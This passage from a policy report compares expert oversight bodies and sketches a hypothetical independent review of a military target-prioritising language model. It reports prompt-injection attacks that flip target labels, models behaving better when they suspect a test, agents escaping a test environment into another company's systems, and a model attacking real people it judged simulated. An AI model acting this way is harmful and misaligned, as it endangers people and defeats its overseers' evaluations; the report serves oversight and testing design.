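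The ethics panel has much weaker access. Ministry staff send members papers at least 48 hours before a meeting, and nothing in the terms of reference lets members ask for more. Taddeo told the Lords that the panel's work so far had consisted of commenting on drafts and that 90 minutes was too short to "even scratch the surface" of many issues.

Two American arrangements fall in between. One is at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance and usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015, senior judges have had to keep a list of at least five outsiders who can get a clearance, and the court normally has to call on one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The outsiders can be lawyers or experts in communications technology. They see the government's application and whatever else the judge considers relevant, but they have no right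 to search an agency's files.

Unlike either British panel, the federally funded centres can get access to suppliers' confidential data through their sponsors, which is one reason they are banned from competing with those suppliers. A review of military AI needs a similar arrangement, because a security clearance doesn't entitle an expert to see a company's model weights or safety filters. Anyone who sees them may then have to give up commercial work in the same field.

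### Who decides on publication

Officials can use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. The technology panel writes a classified annual report for the commissioner, who sends copies to British and Scottish ministers and includes an unclassified version in his own report. The commissioner also decides whether to publish the panel's other advice, although much of it is too sensitive to release, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page.

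The prime minister then decides, in consultation with the commissioner's office, whether any of the annual report must stay secret. Leveson sent his 2024 report to Downing Street on 24 July 2025, and it reached Parliament nearly five months later, on 16 December. He had written nothing that year he thought too sensitive to publish, so even an uncontroversial report can take a long time.

The ethics panel shows how outside pressure can change such rules. Under its terms of reference, dated April 2020, the ministry would keep minutes but not publish them. Members kept asking for more openness. Drone Wars UK then used freedom-of-information law to obtain papers from the first five meetings, some partly redacted. It published them in August 2023 with a critical article, *Military AI*.

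On 15 September 2023, the ministry changed its policy. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record the chair telling members that the Lords inquiry had increased interest in their work and that the ministry now wanted to publish the panel's minutes. In December the Lords committee asked for more, including agendas and an annual transparency report, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). By February 2025 the ministry was publishing minutes "as a matter of routine", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025).

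Published minutes let outsiders see how rarely the panel meets and what it discusses. The December 2025 minutes record a useful debate about AI that helps soldiers choose targets, in which members worried that human judgement could slowly become less central. But the minutes don't show who made each point. The panel did not examine any particular system, and the minutes were easy to publish partly because members had seen so little.

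A guaranteed public summary is harder to arrange when the experts have seen secrets, but it can work. A 1997 law requires the National Academies to publish an abridged version of any report too sensitive to release in full. Their 2012 study of missile defence, for example, put its main argument in a public book and the secret details in a classified annex. The Academies decide what the public version says, though the government still checks it for secrets.

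The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has shown how much a public report can achieve. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The report was not the only cause, since Edward Snowden's leaks had already made the programme notorious, but the board's members had seen the secret evidence and could contradict the officials who defended the programme.

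Experts also need officials to review their reports by a deadline. Classification review of the 1987 study of laser weapons took about seven months. American law now gives officials 180 days to finish reviewing important surveillance court rulings for release, but nobody seems to have set a similarly firm limit for an outside expert's report. A rule that cleared the report automatically if officials missed the deadline would press them to finish on time, but it might also lead them to black out anything they had not had time to check.

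An appeal to someone outside the agency is better tested. In the United States, an interagency panel hears appeals from people seeking the release of classified documents. In its first two decades, it overruled the original agency, at least in part, in most of the cases it decided, though cases could take years. Cleared people may also use the panel to challenge a classification they think is wrong, but Executive Order 13526 excludes writing they must submit for pre-publication review. An expert's own report could therefore be ineligible for one of the few appeals with a good record.

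### Where dissent goes

Even honest experts with good access can be ignored. Calder says this has not happened to the technology panel in her time, and she would raise it with the commissioner if it did. The 2016 Act also lets the panel advise ministers without being asked, although the website mentions only advice that ministers request. Through these routes, the experts can reach only people inside the government or the commissioner's office.

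Ian Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, has proposed that panel members also appear before Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in private if necessary. Calder thinks this would achieve nothing and make the work more bureaucratic. That might be true in a normal year, but the MI5 cases suggest that a system built on trust needs a way to raise the alarm when that trust is misplaced.

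The ethics panel offers better evidence for giving experts a route to legislators. Its outside members may discuss military AI in general terms but may not reveal what the panel discussed. Taddeo criticised the panel's lack of openness and limited role before the Lords without revealing any secrets, and less than five months later the ministry agreed to publish the minutes. The freedom-of-information request may have mattered just as much, but the chair cited the Lords inquiry as a reason for the change, so Parliament's interest had some effect.

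American law gives members of the privacy board a formal right to be heard by requiring the board to report to Congress at least twice a year and include its minority's views. In 2014 two of the five members published their disagreement with the majority's view that the phone records programme was illegal. Readers could compare the arguments, which they can't do with the ethics panel's anonymous minutes. But officials can also quote the dissenters to justify doing nothing.

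Taddeo also suggested a separate British panel with the power to review or veto military operations. Nobody has created one, but the Netherlands does something similar for surveillance. Since 2018 the Dutch intelligence services have needed approval from a three-member commission, known as the TIB, before using most of their more intrusive powers. Two members must have experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. If the commission finds a minister's permission unlawful, the operation can't go ahead. The lower house of parliament proposes candidates, and the government appoints them for six years.

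The Dutch technical expert has an equal vote, while Calder's panel can only advise. But an expert who votes also shares the blame for delays. The services complained that the commission was slowing down their work against foreign hackers, and the government proposed replacing some of the commission's advance checks with supervision during operations. Bert Hubert, a software developer who held the technical seat, resigned over the bill in 2022 and publicly explained why, but parliament still passed it. He could explain his objections without revealing secrets because the bill was public.

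### Cooling-off periods and mixed teams

A cooling-off period makes an expert wait between working for an organisation and reviewing it, or between reviewing a company and taking a job there. American ethics rules already treat an adviser's employers from the past year as a possible source of bias. The technology panel seems to have no such rule. Burns left the government in 2019 and sat on the panel that year. Karen Danesi left GCHQ's cyber security centre in August 2023 and was a member during 2024.

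Both probably brought up-to-date knowledge that an academic would lack, and a longer wait would have made it less useful. This is a bigger problem in AI, where several generations of models can come out in a year. There is no good evidence here on whether waiting makes reviewers more critical. A ban on joining the supplier for a year after the review might work better, because the sponsor would still get the expert's current knowledge. But the sponsor would probably have to compensate the expert for giving up the best-paid jobs in the field.

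A mixed team would combine cleared members with others who refuse a clearance or can't get one. The uncleared members could design the tests, try them on public models and publish the method. Cleared colleagues would then run the tests on the secret system. If the final report left out one of the planned tests, the uncleared members could point this out without knowing any secrets. The team could also include some of the foreign researchers and students whom the clearance rules exclude.

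Teams that mix cleared and uncleared experts are still mostly an idea. In 2018 the technology panel invited critics such as Privacy International and the Open Rights Group to a workshop on how to measure intrusions into privacy. The workshop shows that critics can help cleared experts with a general method, but the critics had no role in an inspection. The Clipper case also supports the idea. The cleared reviewers had left the access field for later, and Matt Blaze found a flaw in it, though nobody had planned for them to work together. A mixed team would be slower, and its cleared members could not tell the others everything they found.

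### The bodies compared

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What experts may see | Who decides on publication | Where dissent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Advisory Panel (UK) | The commissioner | The Home Office, through the commissioner's office | The commissioner, under the terms of appointment | Anything relevant, with a legal power to demand it | The commissioner, and the prime minister for the annual report | The commissioner or ministers |
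| AI Ethics Advisory Panel (UK) | The ministry's permanent secretary | The ministry provides the staff | The ministry | Papers that the ministry sends | The ministry | Anonymous minutes, or general comments in public |
| National Academies committees (US) | The Academies, after public comment | Usually the agency that orders the study; members are volunteers | The Academies | Whatever the agency agrees to show | The Academies, after a check for secrets; the law requires at least an abridged version | A statement in the report |
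| Federally funded research centres (US) | The organisation that runs the centre | The sponsoring agency | The sponsor can end the agreement | Government data and suppliers' confidential data | Mainly the sponsor | The sponsor |
| Surveillance court advisers (US) | Senior judges | The court | The court | The application, and what the judge considers relevant | The government reviews important rulings for release | The judge |
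| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | The president, with the Senate's consent | Congress | The president removed three members in 2025, and they disputed his right to do so | Relevant records from any federal agency | The board, after a check for secrets | Minority views in reports to Congress |
| TIB (Netherlands) | The government, from parliament's candidates | The state | The government, on limited grounds | The case for each operation | The commission, for its annual report | A vote on a binding decision |

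## How would an independent review of a military AI system work now?

No government seems to have published an independent review of a language model that helps to choose targets, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose the US Army runs a commercial language model on a secret network at one headquarters. The model reads intelligence reports and labels each site they mention as a high, medium or low priority for analysts to examine as a possible target. The analysts decide what to pass on to the commander. The Army wants two more headquarters to start using the model in June 2027, and the Pentagon's test office asks a panel of outside experts whether the model is ready. The panel has 30 working days to answer.

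### The questions and the team

The panel and the test office agree on five questions before anyone sees a secret:

- How often does the model give high priority to a site that the reports show to be civilian?
- How often does it miss a real military site?
- Can an enemy change a label by planting text in a document that the model will read?
- How often do busy analysts catch the model's mistakes?
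- Is the version under test the one in use, and who can change it?

The panel may also investigate problems outside these questions, because the SKIPJACK reviewers' narrow task led them to leave the worst flaw for later. The agreement specifies who can dismiss the experts and who decides what to publish.

Five people with security clearances and no stake in the supplier do the secret work: a statistician, a penetration tester, a safety engineer, a psychologist who studies how people use machines, and a retired targeting officer. Two academics without clearances help design the tests and try them on public models. The panel does not consider whether the Army should use AI to find targets at all, because that is a question for politicians.

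### The access clause

The company could refuse to cooperate unless its contract already requires it to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments write audit requirements into their contracts, with particularly strong requirements in defence contracts.

A recent investigation shows how limited an outside review may be without such a clause. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

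In the hypothetical contract, the company must give the panel the exact version the Army uses, with its system prompt and filters. It must also supply a copy with the filters switched off, so the testers can see what would happen if the filters failed. Its engineers must answer questions within two working days and report every change they make during the review. The company may correct factual errors in the draft report but can't watch the tests, because it could then tune the model to pass them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the panel can hold the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

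The Army has to open its records too, including its logs of what analysts asked the model and what they did with the answers.

### How much access do the tests need?

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internal workings, such as the probability the model gave to each word or the activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). With white-box access, testers can examine everything, including the weights, and retrain the model to see how its behaviour changes.

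Outside testers often get little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest reviews that Charnock and colleagues describe last more than 20 working days, so 30 working days would be generous by industry standards.

Brundage and colleagues link access to the confidence that an audit can support. They proposed four levels in January 2026:

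| Level of assurance | Access | Time | Rough cost | When they expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Black-box, with a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| Moderate | Grey-box, with staff interviews and extensive documents | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | White-box, with authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
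| Very high | Everything, with checks for deliberate deception | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes its cost estimates as highly uncertain. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more audits. But the levels are a useful warning about short reviews. In an audit lasting a few weeks, experts have to take much of what the company says on trust, and they would probably miss deliberate concealment. The six-week panel could add a few checks from the next level, such as repeating some of the company's own tests, but it could not vouch for the company as a whole.

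These levels are proposals. Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much access helps with auditing. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's size, how many queries it got and how much of the model it could access.

Extra queries and larger probes helped much more than a view of a model's internal workings in estimating the gap in how it treats two groups of people. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it can be calculated from the outputs alone. The rate at which a model mislabels civilian sites is also an average of outputs, so the panel should be able to measure it with black-box access and enough good cases.

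Access mattered most for catching a dishonest developer who answered one query with the model's response to another. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries were made. They did better with access to the internal layers. If a supplier runs the model in its own cloud and the panel suspects the supplier of faking answers, black-box tests may not be enough.

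Goyal and colleagues also used probes to try to detect lies told by four language models. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Without access to any internal layers, probes trained on 3,000 examples averaged 0.90. With access to one internal layer, 100 examples were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 raised the score to 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average. Even with full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the probes were tested on kinds of lies absent from their training data.

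The tested models were much smaller than the best commercial ones, and the lies came from a benchmark. Still, the results suggest that the panel should ask for one or two internal layers before it presses for the weights. It should also be cautious when a lie detector finds nothing, because a military model might mislead its users in a way nobody has trained the detector to recognise.

### What 300 clean trials can show

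The panel gives the model old reports on 300 civilian sites, and the model does not label any of them high priority. This doesn't prove that it would never make that mistake. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

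If the model completes 300 trials without a failure, reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. With 3,000 trials and no failures, they can be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent. Even a rate of 1 per cent could be too high. At that rate, a model that labelled 2,000 civilian sites a day would wrongly give high priority to 20 of them.

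The panel must test military sites as well, because a model that labelled everything low priority would pass the civilian test perfectly. Someone also has to establish the correct label for each site. Suppose two experts each spend 20 minutes on every site without seeing the model's label. For 300 civilian and 300 military sites, each expert would need 200 hours, or 25 working days, which just fits into a six-week review. For 3,000 civilian sites alone, each would need 125 working days. The review can therefore support a claim of "below 1 per cent" but not "below 0.1 per cent", unless the Army already has thousands of reliably labelled cases.

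Even the weaker claim depends on the trials being independent and similar to real operations. If the 300 cases are really 30 sites, each described in ten slightly different ways, they may be little more informative than 30 trials, which would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. If one civilian site in five appears only in machine-translated reports in real operations, and the panel's trials included no such reports, the model could fail on every one of those sites. Its overall failure rate could then be above 20 per cent even though it passed every trial.

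*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system. The rules require a test strategy but are less specific about how to set a pass mark for a system whose answers vary, or how to test it when conditions change. Separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office covers both in more detail. The panel should agree on a pass mark with the test office before the trials, so that neither can change it after seeing the results.

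### Testing the analysts too

The harm a model's mistakes do depends partly on how many of them analysts catch. If the model mislabels 20 civilian sites a day and analysts catch 15 of the errors, five get through. If analysts catch only five, 15 get through. A test of the model alone can't show how many errors analysts will miss.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how officers can come to approve an AI system's suggestions with little scrutiny. They have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest, and they approve more suggestions as the system becomes more reliable and approval becomes routine. The paper recommends measuring how often officers reject a suggestion and recording why. The panel's psychologist therefore plants wrong labels in an exercise run at the pace of a busy day and counts how many the analysts reject.

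The panel also needs to know how well the analysts work without the model. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) provides a baseline measurement of the mental workload of Brazilian Air Force image analysts writing target reports by hand. In a later trial, the same analysts will work both with and without a language model. The American panel could copy that design, comparing each analyst's work with and without the model so that differences in skill between analysts don't distort the result.

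### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave better if it recognises a test. UK AISI found signs of such recognition in recent work on whether people can still monitor advanced models, summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that allow people to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

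This could badly weaken the evidence from the 300 trials. If the model suspected it was being tested in 96 per cent of them, only 12 would show how it behaved without that suspicion. In the worst case, where suspicion completely changed its behaviour, those 12 would support only the claim that the rate was below about 22 per cent. But a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act normally, and sorting ordinary reports may arouse less suspicion than a test of its conduct.

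Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line to a task to tell Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model then cheated in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent without the line. The same line hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 per cent to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

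In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

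Models can also mistake reality for a test. During one of UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. The panel should therefore count every failure and not rely on the model's own account of what it would do.

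The best protection is to examine the model's real work. The Army already uses the model at one headquarters, so the panel can draw a random sample from the logs of labels the model produced before anyone planned a review. These cases also have the right mix of sites and reports, though nobody may have confirmed what was at some of the sites. The panel could use both the logs and the trials, and should trust the logs if the model made more mistakes in them.

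### The secret report and the decision

Suppose the model passes the 300 ordinary civilian cases, and the logs look similar. But when the penetration tester hides instructions in documents, the model raises a civilian site to high priority in 12 of 40 attempts. The analysts reject five of the 12, so seven get past both the model and the analysts. The panel advises the Army not to expand use of the system until the Army has fixed this weakness and the panel has repeated the attack.

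The secret report contains the wording of the attacks, the affected sources and every failed case. It goes to the armed services committees in Congress, the head of the test office and the Army official who will decide on the expansion. The panel can't veto the expansion, but the official has 30 days to accept its advice or reject it in writing, and the committees see the reasons.

The public summary is about a page long. It gives the questions, the number of trials, the main conclusion and any access the panel asked for but did not get. It also discloses whether the conclusion depends on secret evidence, as METR's review of Anthropic did. It leaves out the attack and its success rate. The panel may publish once the Army has fixed the weakness or after 90 days, whichever comes first, so the Army can't suppress the summary by never fixing the weakness.

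The summary also needs to state when the findings expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model stays the same. A new system prompt, a looser filter or another source of documents can change how the whole system behaves. They propose that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold.

Replacing the model, as the Pentagon did in Maven, is the clearest reason to start the review again. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested how several language models chose targets in simulated military decisions. The choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk, while differences between world regions were rarely significant.

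Repeating the tests should be much quicker than creating them, because the experts have already worked out the right answers. The test office could run the 600 cases again after every update and call the panel back if the results changed. It would have to keep the cases secret from the company and replace some of them regularly. The analysts would also need another exercise if an update changed what they saw on the screen.

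### Who could host a review today?

UK AISI has much of the technical experience such a review would need. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the Ministry of Defence. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of testing by the institute in areas such as cyber security, biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour. The institute has priority access to leading models. It also works with outside research organisations, so academics can contribute to its research, but it has not announced any role for them in reviewing secret military systems. Before the institute could review such a system, the Ministry of Defence would have to invite it to do so and give it access to the ministry's logs.

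The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of NIST, which organised the SKIPJACK review. The center mainly tests commercial models, under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST could invite outside experts again, but there is no public sign that academics have a standing role in assessing the Pentagon's classified AI.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether academics take part. The framework would not replace the hypothetical review, because that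 review would take six weeks, longer than the 30 days of access, and a test before release can't show how Army analysts will use the model months later.

The defence authorisation act that became law on 18 December 2025 also requires a cross-functional team at the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing the department's AI models, but it does not seem to guarantee outside academics a place. The Pentagon's test office is still the most natural American sponsor for an independent review, because it reports to Congress as well as the defence secretary, but after the 2025 cuts it would need more money and staff. A federally funded research centre could manage the panel, since these centres can already handle suppliers' confidential data.

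### Would it be too slow or cause leaks?

*Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that defence officials argue AI is too powerful to sideline while adversaries are using it. The Pentagon's strategy documents call for a "wartime" approach to removing obstacles to testing and deployment. FAS's *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* argues that the armed forces should not adopt AI faster than they can test it, because AI companies do not yet have a mature system for testing high-stakes national security uses.

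In the hypothetical case, the six-week review delays only the expansion, because the first headquarters keeps using the model. That delay is still serious if soldiers elsewhere need the tool now. In an emergency, a commander could go ahead before the panel finished, as long as the commander recorded the reasons and the review continued. A bigger problem is that a top secret clearance takes eight months to get. The Pentagon would need a standing group of experts who already had clearances, and would have to pay them enough to stay available. A $1 million review would cost less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's planned spending on Maven.

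The worry about leaks is also reasonable, since every extra person who knows a secret could reveal it. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could work out a model's size and design from its word probabilities, or unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. They suggest temporary accounts, records of everything the testers do, and giving each person only the information their task requires. On a secret network, the panel would work inside a secure facility, and perhaps only the safety engineer would see the model's internal layers. Newer tools could let outsiders run tests without seeing the model or revealing their questions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one such tool, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

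Even a public summary that is harmless on its own could help an enemy who combines it with other documents. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described this risk to Lawrence when discussing the Pentagon's plan to use AI to classify information. The panel can reduce the risk by using the same short format every time and reporting "below 1 per cent" instead of an exact rate. But Wallin also agreed with the Pentagon that it classifies too much. The department wrote in a memo that outdated procedures delay the release of important information and damage public trust, so it is harder for officials to argue that an outside review should publish nothing.
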